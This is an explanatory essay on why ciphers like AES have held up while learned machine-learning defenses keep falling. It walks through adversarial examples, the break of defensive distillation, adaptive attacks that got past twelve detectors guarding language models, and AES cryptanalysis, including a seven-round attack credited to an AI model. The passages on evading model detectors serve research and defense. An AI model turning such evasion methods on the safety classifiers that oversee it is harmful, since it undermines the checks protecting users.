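# Why cryptography produced durable static defenses while machine-learning security did not

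## Ciphers, learned defenses and attackers who adapt

Cryptography protects information with mathematical procedures, so that only someone who holds a secret key can read or alter it. A cipher, for example, keeps an eavesdropper from reading a message. Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. These programs can also serve as defenses, by trying to stop a malicious file or a fraudulent request before it does harm. The cipher AES has been public for more than 25 years and nobody has published a practical break, while researchers have usually defeated defenses made from trained models soon after they started trying.

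Machine-learning researchers noticed the contrast early. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that "in cryptography, the defender seems to have the advantage" because, if the software is correct and a few reasonable assumptions hold, one person can reliably send another a message that an attacker cannot decrypt. They knew of no machine-learning defense that could resist a wide variety of attacks.

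### Ciphers and keys

A cipher turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back again. The output depends on the key, a secret string of bits that the sender and receiver share. One such cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) picked its design in an open competition in 2000 and made it a standard the following year.

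AES works on blocks of 128 bits (16 bytes). NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) defines a block cipher as a family of permutations of blocks, with the key selecting one of them. "Permutation" here means that each possible block goes to a different output block, which is why the receiver can undo the process. The standard includes a worked example in hexadecimal, where two characters stand for one byte. A 16-byte key starting with 2b 7e 15 16 encrypts a plaintext block starting with 32 43 f6 a8 to a ciphertext block starting with 39 25 84 1d.

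Someone without the key could try every key in turn. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so there are $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A machine that tested a trillion keys a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. Because guessing is impractical, cryptanalysts spend their time on whether a faster method exists.

Everything about AES is public except the key. This openness follows a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published in 1883. His essay *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and apparatus. He reasoned that if many people in an army hold the codebook, it could be lost in any engagement. A key, by contrast, should be short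 enough to remember and easy to change.

Kerckhoffs thought a cipher had to resist for longer than three or four hours, which some officers considered enough because orders in the field soon go out of date. A besieged commander's message may matter for much longer than a day, and once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every later message in that key.

The modern form of the rule, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a cryptosystem's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. Claude Shannon, who gave cryptography its theoretical basis, put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". The principle requires designers to assume that the attacker already has the design, but not to publish it.

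### Classifiers as defenses

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "malware" or "benign" for a file. Many classifiers are neural networks, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes as functions with trainable parameters. The parameters are numbers, often many millions of them, and the output is a probability for each category.

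Training sets those numbers. The engineers supply examples labeled with the right answers and a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The training program calculates the gradient, which is how the loss changes as each parameter changes, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. When training stops, the parameters are fixed, and they determine how the classifier treats every later input, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

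The same calculation is just as useful to an attacker, as Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many of these defenses, explained in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's parameters to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase it.

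The result is an adversarial example: an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. The best-known case starts with a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added to each image $x$ the pattern

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y$ is the correct label. Taking only the sign of the gradient means that every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. To a person the picture still shows the same panda. The network labeled it a gibbon, with high confidence.

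Goodfellow and colleagues argued that so small a change can matter because its effects add up across many input values. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ input values and the weights have average size $m$, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A small color photograph has about 150,000 values. With weights averaging 0.01 and $\epsilon$ at 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

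A learned defense is a trained model that someone relies on to stop an attacker. Sometimes the model that does the main job must itself resist attack, as with a car's road-sign reader trained to cope with tampered signs. In other systems, a separate detector checks inputs before they reach the main program and blocks any it classifies as hostile. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined several such detectors for language models, most of them small text classifiers trained on both ordinary prompts and known attacks. Such a detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can look for adversarial examples against it too.

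### Threat models and adaptive attacks

AES and a malware classifier are both static defenses, meaning that once deployed, neither changes in response to the attacker. People who use AES change their keys, but the algorithm stays the same. When NIST revised the standard in 2023, it improved the explanations and kept the technical specifications. Vendors retrain their detectors from time to time, but attackers can study the same fixed function until the next release.

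A defense can be judged only against a particular kind of attacker. A threat model states what that attacker knows, can do and wants. For an image classifier, it might assume an attacker who wants any wrong label, can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and has a full copy of the model. A common threat model for a cipher assumes that the attacker knows the complete algorithm, can have messages they choose encrypted, and lacks only the key and unlimited computing power. In malware detection, limiting the size of the change makes little sense, because an attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like as long as it still does its damage.

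People who write attacks must also follow the defense's threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a defense claims to withstand changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that succeeds under another measure may be valuable research but doesn't break the defense.

They also apply Kerckhoffs's principle to learned defenses. The defender has to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and may keep a secret only under conditions that a cryptographer would accept: it must be efficient to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the actual one to recover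 the vector.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it targets. Withstanding existing attacks that were built to defeat other systems is much weaker evidence that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues give a calculation that helps show why. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who runs a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will probably conclude that the system never fails. An attacker who understands the system can search for an input that makes it fail instead of trying inputs at random.

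How much computation to allow the attacker is partly a matter of judgment, and Nasr and colleagues would allow a lot. They accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone can muster. But they see an important difference between such systems and a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

### Two defenses that held until someone studied them

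Kerckhoffs was writing against much misplaced confidence in ciphers. General Lewal, a former head of France's staff college, had claimed that ciphers with a "variable base" were unreadable, or at least extraordinarily hard to read. In these ciphers the substitution changes from letter to letter, usually according to a keyword. With a five-letter keyword, the 1st, 6th and 11th letters of the message shift by one amount, the 2nd, 7th and 12th by another, and so on. Counting letters across the whole message, the codebreaker's oldest method, then fails because an E is enciphered differently depending on its position.

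It does not defeat someone who has thought about how the cipher works. The keyword repeats, so fragments that recur in the ciphertext tend to lie a multiple of its length apart, and that gives the length away. The codebreaker then sorts the letters into five piles. Within each pile every E has become the same letter, and counting works again. Kerckhoffs promised his readers a new procedure of his own against the most common of these systems. He was amazed that scholars were recommending ciphers for wartime use that a moderately experienced codebreaker could open in under an hour. The War Ministry had already had a warning. A telegram in cipher arrived one Sunday when the official in charge of the ciphers was away, and the minister asked an officer to try it without the key. He had it in a few hours. (Luckily he was the minister's son.)

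Machine learning has a close counterpart in defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it as protection against adversarial examples. The defender first trains a network in the usual way, on labels such as "dog", and then trains a second network on the probabilities that the first one produces, such as "95% dog". On one of the networks tested, this cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also worked against a second published attack, the fast gradient sign method, which was used to make the panda picture.

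In the same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explained why those attacks were failing. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts raw scores into probabilities. Distillation makes the raw scores very large, so the probabilities sit extremely close to 0 or 1 and hardly move when a pixel changes. Papernot and colleagues had themselves found that the gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$. This leaves an attack that follows the gradient with almost no information, but the inputs that fool the network still exist. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down before the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and ran it on images of handwritten digits. The attack made the network output a wrong digit of their choice for 96.4% of the images, while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. By their account,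 the distilled network was no more resistant to this kind of attack than an undefended one.

### The puzzle

In both cryptography and machine-learning security, the defender commits to a fixed design, and the attacker then has time to study it. AES has held up under these conditions, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks on thirteen learned defenses for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues got past twelve more recent ones for language models. The attacker's advantage of moving second therefore doesn't explain why AES is safer than a distilled network.

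The gap between cryptography and machine learning is so wide that "broken" means different things in the two fields. Carlini (2021) illustrated this with rough figures from the computer scientist David Evans. In cryptography, an attack should succeed with probability $2^{-128}$, and people call the system broken if someone raises that to $2^{-127}$. For ordinary computer systems, the corresponding figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$. In machine learning, a defense that stops half of all attacks is doing well, and it counts as broken once every attack succeeds. Carlini judged that machine-learning security was where cryptography had been before Shannon.

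Comparing the best cipher with typical learned defenses makes cryptography look stronger than it is. AES has survived, but many other ciphers were broken, including Lewal's favorites. Some of the cryptography now in use is also flawed. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

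Even with those allowances, a difference remains, and people have offered several explanations for it. Cryptographers can state exactly what would count as a break, whereas nobody has a formula for "malicious" or for what a person would call a panda. The user of a cipher holds a secret that the attacker lacks. Each extra bit of key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the user. The most common explanation combines a culture of public attack, in which rival experts spend years trying to break a design before anyone depends on it, with hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no feasible computation solves some stated problem. AES doesn't fit the hardness part well, because nobody has proved that breaking it would require solving any simpler problem that mathematicians believe to be hard.

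## How AES works and what attacks on it have achieved

AES has no proof of that kind, but its structure is regular enough that its designers could prove some narrower results about it, and researchers have been publishing attempts to break it for close to thirty years. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, two Belgian cryptographers, submitted the design in 1998 under the name Rijndael. AES is Rijndael with the block length fixed at 128 bits.

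### One round, step by step

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four square, filling one column at a time. It then repeatedly applies the same four steps to the square, and each pass is called a round. The steps have had two sets of names, and Daemen and Rijmen (2003), in *Note on naming*, recommended the ones in the standard: SubBytes, ShiftRows, MixColumns and AddRoundKey.

SubBytes replaces every byte with another one, using a fixed 256-entry table called the S-box, which comes from a formula. The formula treats the 256 possible bytes as a small number system, written $GF(2^8)$, in which every byte except zero has a reciprocal. It takes the reciprocal of the input (zero stays zero), mixes the bits of the result in a fixed linear way and adds a constant. Adding two bytes in this system means XORing them, or comparing them bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ.

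ShiftRows leaves the top row alone and rotates the other three by one, two and three places, so four bytes that shared a column end up in four different columns. MixColumns then replaces each column with weighted sums of its four bytes, so each output byte depends on all four input bytes. Finally, AddRoundKey XORs the square with a 128-bit round key. AES calculates the round keys from the secret key, one for each round and an extra one that it adds before the first round. Without that extra key, anyone could undo the steps before the first key addition, so those steps would add no security.

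NIST's worked example shows what happens to a single byte. The plaintext starts with 32 and the key starts with 2b, and XORing the two gives 19. The S-box turns 19 into d4, which ShiftRows leaves in place because it is in the top row. Its column is now d4 bf 5d 30, and MixColumns changes that to 04 66 81 e5. The round ends by XORing 04 with a0, the first byte of the next round key, which gives a4.

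AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14. The last round skips MixColumns, which makes decryption more similar in structure to encryption and, according to Daemen and Rijmen, has no effect on security.

SubBytes is the only nonlinear step in AES. Without it, every bit of ciphertext would be an XOR of plaintext and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. Without the mixing steps, AES would amount to 16 separate one-byte ciphers. With the mixing, changing one byte of plaintext affects four bytes after one round and all 16 after two.

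### Following a difference through the cipher

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described differential cryptanalysis around 1990, and designers of symmetric ciphers have had to plan for it ever since. The attacker takes two plaintexts that differ in a chosen way, has both encrypted under the same unknown key, and studies how the ciphertexts differ. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson counts most later techniques as variations on differential cryptanalysis.

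Differences are useful to an attacker because most of AES changes them predictably. The round key cancels, since $(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. ShiftRows and MixColumns are linear, so anyone can calculate what they do to a difference. Only the S-box creates uncertainty, because its output difference depends on the input bytes themselves, which the attacker doesn't know. For any nonzero input difference and any output difference, 0, 2 or 4 of the 256 possible input bytes produce that output difference. The attacker can therefore predict the output difference with probability at most $4/256 = 2^{-6}$. An S-box picked at random would typically allow a higher probability, $2^{-5}$ or $2^{-4}$.

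A trail is a prediction of the difference after each round. Suppose an attacker has a trail that covers all but the last round or two and holds with probability $p$. They encrypt somewhat more than $1/p$ pairs, so that a few should follow the trail. Then they guess part of the final round key, use it to undo the end of the cipher, and check whether the predicted difference appears more often than it would by chance. If it does, the guess is probably right.

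Daemen and Rijmen set out to make $p$ too small to exploit. An S-box is active if its input byte differs between the two encryptions being compared. Each active S-box reduces $p$ by a factor of at least $2^6$, so the designers needed to show that every trail has many active S-boxes. Their proof relies on the property of MixColumns that if any bytes in a column differ, the number of differing input bytes plus the number of differing output bytes is at least 5. For example, changing one input byte changes all four output bytes.

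The count over four rounds goes like this:

- Let $Q$ be the number of columns with a difference when MixColumns acts in round 1. Each has at least 5 differing bytes, counting both sides of the step. The bytes going in come from active S-boxes in round 1, and those coming out enter active S-boxes in round 2. Rounds 1 and 2 therefore have at least $5Q$ active S-boxes.
- By the same reasoning, rounds 3 and 4 have at least $5Q'$, where $Q'$ is the number of such columns in round 3.
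- Now take any one column with a difference in round 2, with $i$ differing bytes going into MixColumns and $j$ coming out, so that $i + j \geq 5$. ShiftRows collected the $i$ bytes from $i$ different columns, so $Q \geq i$. In the next round it will send the $j$ bytes to $j$ different columns, so $Q' \geq j$. Hence $Q + Q' \geq 5$.

A four-round trail has at least $5 \times 5 = 25$ active S-boxes, so its probability is at most $(2^{-6})^{25} = 2^{-150}$.

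There are only $2^{128}$ possible blocks, which make $2^{127}$ pairs with any chosen difference. An attacker who encrypted all of them would expect $2^{127} \times 2^{-150} = 2^{-23}$ pairs to follow the trail, or about one chance in eight million that even a single pair does. This calculation covers only four of AES-128's ten rounds. The same count of active S-boxes also limits linear cryptanalysis, the other standard technique, which looks for XORs of plaintext and ciphertext bits that equal 0 noticeably more or less than half the time.

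### What the 25 S-boxes do not rule out

The bound applies to a single trail, but an attacker cares only about the differences at the two ends. Many trails can connect the same ends, and their probabilities add up. Daemen and Rijmen acknowledged in *AES and the Wide Trail Design Strategy* (2002) that the combined probability can be significantly higher than that of any single trail. The $2^{-150}$ figure is also an estimate that assumes the S-boxes are independent.

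An attacker can also predict only which bytes of the two blocks differ, rather than the exact differences. One such pattern reaches the minimum of 25 active bytes, with 1 in the first round, then 4, 16 and 4. Any single trail with this pattern is useless to the attacker, but accepting every trail that fits the pattern makes a match far more likely. According to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, about $2^{113}$ chosen plaintexts are enough to expect one pair that follows the pattern and whose difference narrows back to a single byte at the end.

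The designers of AES themselves published the Square attack, named after an earlier cipher of theirs. It follows a set of 256 plaintexts rather than pairs. The plaintexts are identical except in one byte, which takes all 256 values. After two rounds, each of the 16 bytes takes all 256 values across the set. After the third round this is no longer true, but the 256 bytes in each position still XOR to zero. Another pass through the S-box generally destroys this property.

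This gives the attacker a simple way to test key guesses on a four-round cipher. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round key, uses it to undo the last S-box in all 256 ciphertexts, and XORs the resulting bytes. If the XOR isn't zero, the guess was wrong. About one wrong guess in 256 passes the test. Guessing more key bytes lets the attacker add a round at each end, for six in all. The attack would work equally well with a different S-box, so making the S-box more resistant to differential attacks wouldn't stop it.

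### The record since 1998

By the time NIST reviewed the finalists of its competition in 2000, cryptanalysts had improved on the Square attack. They had reorganized its sums, which cut the work for six rounds from $2^{72}$ operations to $2^{44}$. They had also attacked seven rounds, but this required $2^{128} - 2^{119}$ plaintexts with their encryptions, which is all but one in 512 of the possible blocks. Cryptographers count this as an attack even though someone with that collection could decrypt almost any ciphertext by looking it up, without the key.

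Later attacks on seven rounds use the meet-in-the-middle method. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir reduced the complexity to $2^{116}$ in 2010, and Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced it to $2^{99}$ operations with $2^{105}$ plaintexts in 2013.

Two published attacks cover the full cipher. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich described an attack that would recover AES-256 keys in about $2^{99.5}$ steps, instead of the $2^{256}$ needed to try every key. It makes the unusual assumption that the attacker sees encryptions under four different secret keys and chooses how those keys differ. Software that picks its keys at random never gives an attacker this opportunity. Daemen and Rijmen had nonetheless considered such related-key attacks and thought it "very improbable" that one would succeed.

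The biclique attack, which Andrey Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011, needs only one key and works on all ten rounds of AES-128. It is close to trying every key, but it shares parts of the calculation among groups of keys, which reduces the work by a factor of about four.

| Year | Attack | Rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Time (roughly, in encryptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
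| 1998 | Square attack | 6 of 10 | $2^{32}$ | $2^{72}$ |
| 2000 | Square attack, faster sums | 6 of 10 | $6 \times 2^{32}$ | $2^{44}$ |
| 2000 | Square attack, nearly all blocks | 7 of 10 | $2^{128} - 2^{119}$ | $2^{120}$ |
| 2009 | Related keys, AES-256 | 14 of 14 | $2^{99.5}$, under four keys | $2^{99.5}$ |
| 2010 | Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir | 7 of 10 | $2^{116}$ | $2^{116}$ |
| 2011 | Biclique | 10 of 10 | $2^{88}$ | $2^{126.1}$ |
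| 2013 | Derbez, Fouque and Jean | 7 of 10 | $2^{105}$ | $2^{99}$ |
| 2026 | Möbius Bridge, found by Claude Mythos Preview | 7 of 10 | $2^{105}$ | $2^{89.3}$ to $2^{91.4}$ |

The designers of AES stated in their submission that no attack should recover a key faster than trying every key, and they explicitly counted related-key weaknesses as failures. Attacks in 2009 and 2011 each showed that AES falls short of this goal, but neither puts anyone's data at risk. AES therefore has no known practical break, though calling it "unbroken" is a little too strong.

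Apart from related-key attacks and the factor-of-four speedup over brute force, attacks on AES-128 reached seven rounds in 2000 and have gone no further, although the work needed to break seven rounds has since fallen by a factor of about a billion. Longer keys leave attackers more room, because an attack that takes $2^{200}$ steps is still faster than a search through $2^{256}$ keys. Meet-in-the-middle attacks have reached ten of AES-256's 14 rounds.

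The quick spread of changes probably explains much of this. In the seven-round attacks, the attacker must guess four bytes of the final round key to undo the last round in the places that matter. With one more round, each of those four bytes would depend on four more, so the attacker would have to guess all 16 bytes of a round key, which is as much work as guessing the AES-128 key itself.

### The attack that an AI model found

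Nasr and Carlini's 2026 paper improves on the 2013 attack, and its central idea came from Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic. The older attack splits seven rounds into one round at the start, a core of four, and two at the end. If 256 inputs to the core differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value, then a given byte of the output forms a sequence of 256 bytes. There are $2^{2048}$ possible sequences of this length, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most $2^{200}$ of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole sequence.

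An attacker can therefore list the possible sequences in a table in advance. They then guess the key bytes they need in the outer rounds, strip those rounds off the real ciphertexts, and look up the resulting sequence. If the guess is wrong, the sequence almost certainly isn't in the table. A table of $2^{200}$ entries is useless against a 128-bit key, but the attacks of 2010 and 2013 shrank it to $2^{88}$ by keeping only sequences that belong to a pair with a suitable pattern of differences.

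They also eliminated some of the guessing. One key byte at the start only changes the order of the sequence, so the 2010 attack compared the values as an unordered collection. Another unknown byte, near the end, was harder to eliminate because it is on the far side of an S-box. In 2013 the attacker still had to try all 256 possible values and do a new lookup for each.

Nasr and Carlini describe a way around those 256 trials, which exploits the formula behind the S-box. Let $s$ be the first of the 256 core outputs, and let $d$ be the difference between it and another one. The table contains the $d$ values. The attacker sees the outputs only after they have gone through the S-box and picked up the unknown key byte. XORing two of them removes the key byte, and undoing the linear part of the S-box leaves the difference of two reciprocals:

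$$\frac{1}{s} \oplus \frac{1}{s \oplus d} = \frac{d}{s(s \oplus d)}.$$

Taking the reciprocal of this gives a value $g$ that the attacker can calculate:

$$g = s^2 \cdot \frac{1}{d} \oplus s.$$

The attacker doesn't know $s$, but it is the same for the whole collection, so the $g$ values are the $1/d$ values multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. The new attack brings both collections to a standard size and position so that they can be compared directly. It then takes a fingerprint of each result, so one comparison replaces 256. The method is called the Möbius Bridge, after the mathematical name for this type of formula.

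But the fingerprint takes work to calculate. The most direct method needs about $2^{19}$ table lookups per guess, which would have made the new attack slightly slower than the one from 2013. Several shortcuts cut this to between about 390 and 1,700 lookups. In theory, this makes the new attack 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, depending on how the work is counted.

Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, questioned how real the speed-up is, since nobody can run the attack. Nasr and Carlini timed the main components of both attacks on the same machine. When those timings are scaled up, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster than the 2013 attack with the new shortcuts added. The speed-up therefore looks real, though smaller than the top of the range.

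Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took Claude about a week and cost roughly 100,000 US dollars. In early runs, Claude kept concluding that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. A researcher sent it a handful of short messages telling it to stop switching to easier targets and look for something worth publishing. Claude had the central idea three days after it started on seven rounds.

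Checking the attack took two researchers nearly a month, longer than finding it. They ran the whole attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but they used two shortcuts that no attacker would have. They built only the table entry that should match, and they used the key to find the right pair of plaintexts. They also tested all $2^{32}$ guesses for four of the key bytes, and only the correct one matched. A machine-checked proof puts an upper limit on how often random data would match the complete fingerprint by accident. The proof doesn't cover the shortened fingerprint that the attack stores to save space, so the evidence for the attack's error rate comes from the experiments.

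None of this reduces the amount of data an attacker needs. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just streaming $2^{105}$ blocks at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The attack can trade data for memory, and its most balanced version needs a little over $2^{96}$ each of data, memory and time, compared with $2^{99}$ for the older attack. Aumasson suggested that the more significant finding may be that Mythos found no stronger attack.

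### The security margin and its price

A cipher's security margin is the gap between the strongest version that someone has broken and the version in use. The best attack Daemen and Rijmen knew of broke six rounds, so they added four, for a total of ten. Two rounds are enough to spread a change over the whole block, so the four extra rounds in effect add one complete spreading step at each end of the cipher. The Square attack uses a regularity across four rounds to break six. Breaking ten the same way would require a regularity across eight.

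Three of those four spare rounds are left. Some cryptographers call the ratio of total rounds to attacked rounds the safety factor. It was 10/6 (1.67) at submission, fell to 10/7 (1.43) in 2000, and has stayed there.

NIST was wary of relying on this number. In principle, the full cipher could be secure even if a version with one round fewer isn't. The measure also penalizes designs that attract more study. Still, attacks only get better, so NIST thought it prudent to look for a generous margin. Several people asked it to add rounds to Rijndael before making it a standard. NIST declined, partly because they didn't agree on how many to add and partly because all the performance measurements would have needed redoing.

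Each extra round adds the same small amount of work for the user, so going from 10 rounds to 14 makes encryption about 40% slower. An extra round can add far more work for the attacker. Going from six rounds to seven adds about 17% to the user's work, while the attacks in the table go from $2^{44}$ operations to about $2^{89}$ and need vastly more data. Cryptographers can therefore use a few extra rounds to add a lot of safety against attacks they haven't thought of yet.

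Adding rounds doesn't protect against every attack. AES-256 has 14 rounds, four more than AES-128, but the related-key attack works against all 14 because it exploits a weakness in how AES-256 derives its round keys.

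## What hardness assumptions and security proofs provide

A security margin measures only how far known attacks fall short. To say anything about attacks nobody has thought of yet, cryptographers need a definition of a successful attack that doesn't depend on the attacker's method, and they usually write this definition as a game.

### The distinguishing game

In the security game for a block cipher, a referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee puts AES with a random key in a box. On tails, the box holds a random permutation, which is a random one-to-one mapping of the $2^{128}$ possible blocks onto themselves. The attacker can have the box encrypt or decrypt any blocks, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and then guesses what the box contains. According to Desai and Miner (2000), Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff introduced this notion for permutations, and Bellare, Kilian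 and Rogaway made a random permutation the standard of comparison.

The attacker $A$ has an advantage of

$$\mathrm{Adv}(A) = \left|\Pr[A \text{ answers "AES"} \mid \text{AES}] - \Pr[A \text{ answers "AES"} \mid \text{random permutation}]\right|.$$

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1.

An attacker can easily win this game against AES reduced to three rounds. They submit the 256 plaintexts of the Square attack and XOR the outputs, which always gives zero. A random permutation gives zero with a probability of about $2^{-128}$, so the attacker's advantage is almost exactly 1, even though they haven't learned any of the key.

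Cryptographers count this as a win because they want to use AES as a component of larger systems. If no feasible attacker can tell AES from a random permutation, any system that would resist feasible attacks when built with a random permutation will also resist them when built with AES.

The word "feasible" is essential because an attacker with unlimited computing power could ask for two encryptions and check whether any of the $2^{128}$ keys is consistent with both. An attacker who can try only $t$ keys gets an advantage of about $t/2^{128}$. A cipher has 128-bit security if the best known attack needs about $2^{128}$ operations.

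### The one-time pad and counter mode

The one-time pad keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender XORs the two. For any ciphertext $c$ and any message $m$ of the same length, exactly one key, $c \oplus m$, turns $m$ into $c$. All keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message but its length. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor lists the one-time pad among the few exceptions to the rule that cryptography needs hardness assumptions.

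People seldom use the one-time pad because its key must be as long as the message. Before sending a gigabyte, the two parties must already share a gigabyte of secret random bits, which strangers on the internet don't. The parties must also use those bits only once. If they reuse them, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. That is often enough to work out both messages.

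Counter mode imitates the one-time pad with a 16-byte key. The sender encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES and XORs the results with the message. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) analyzes how secure counter mode is if the block cipher is secure.

The proof has two steps. Suppose an attacker $A$ can tell counter-mode ciphertexts from random strings, but does worse when a random permutation replaces AES. Then a program $B$ could use $A$ to play the distinguishing game. $B$ has the box encrypt the counters, passes the resulting ciphertexts to $A$, and copies $A$'s answer. This is a reduction, because it turns any successful attack on counter mode into a successful attack on AES.

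The other step deals with the random permutation. It sends different counters to different blocks, so the pad never contains the same block twice, whereas truly random blocks occasionally coincide. Among $q$ random blocks of $n$ bits there are $q(q-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $2^{-n}$. Adding the two steps together gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\text{counter mode}}(A) \leq \mathrm{Adv}_{\text{AES}}(B) + \frac{q(q-1)}{2^{n+1}}.$$

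The last term is roughly $q^2/2^{n+1}$. Iwata's *New Blockcipher Modes of Operation* (2006) points out that an attacker who looks for repeated blocks comes within a constant factor of this term, so nobody can improve the bound much.

After $2^{48}$ AES blocks, about 4.5 petabytes, the last term is $2^{-33}$, or one in nine billion. It reaches one half after $2^{64}$ blocks, about 300 exabytes. For Triple DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, it reaches one half after only 34 gigabytes, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour. The proof therefore gives users a practical rule for when to change keys, and shows that a longer key wouldn't reduce this term.

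The exact assumption matters too. In *From Known-Plaintext Security to Chosen-Plaintext Security*, Damgård (2001) proved that if a cipher is secure only against attackers who see plaintexts and their ciphertexts but can't choose the plaintexts, counter mode built on it may not be secure even against such attackers. Counter mode always encrypts consecutive numbers, and a cipher could be secure on typical blocks but not on those.

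### Rabin's scheme and factoring

The counter-mode proof reduces one cryptographic scheme to another. In public-key cryptography, a reduction can lead to a problem that mathematicians studied for its own sake. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) gave an early example. The public key is $n = pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. In its simplest form, the scheme maps a number $x$ to the remainder of $x^2$ after division by $n$. Anyone can compute this, but reversing it means finding a square root modulo $n$, which is easy for someone who knows $p$ and $q$.

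Rabin proved that anyone who can find these square roots can also factor $n$. To factor $n$, they pick a random number $k$, square it, and run the root-finding program on the result. The square has four roots, and the program's output doesn't depend on which of them was picked. Half the time it returns a root $k_1$ other than $k$ and $-k$, and then the greatest common divisor of $k - k_1$ and $n$ is one of the prime factors of $n$.

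If $n = 77$ and $k = 10$, then $k^2 = 100$, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the program returns 32, subtracting 10 gives 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11. If it returns 45, the same calculation gives 7. The other two roots don't reveal a factor, so the person picks another $k$ and tries again.

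If finding a square root takes $F(n)$ steps, factoring takes about $2F(n)$. Even a program that finds roots for only one square in a thousand can be used to factor in about $2000F(n)$ steps. Rabin stressed this because a forger can search through many useful messages, such as payment instructions, for one whose signature is easy to forge. He contrasted his scheme with RSA, which is no harder to break than factoring and might be easier.

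The proof can also serve as an attack. In Rabin's scheme, signing involves computing a square root. An attacker who could get the signer to compute roots of numbers the attacker chose could follow the steps above and factor the signer's key. Rabin prevented this by having the signer add a random suffix to each message and hash the result, so the attacker can't effectively control which number the signer takes the root of.

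### From every lattice to random equations

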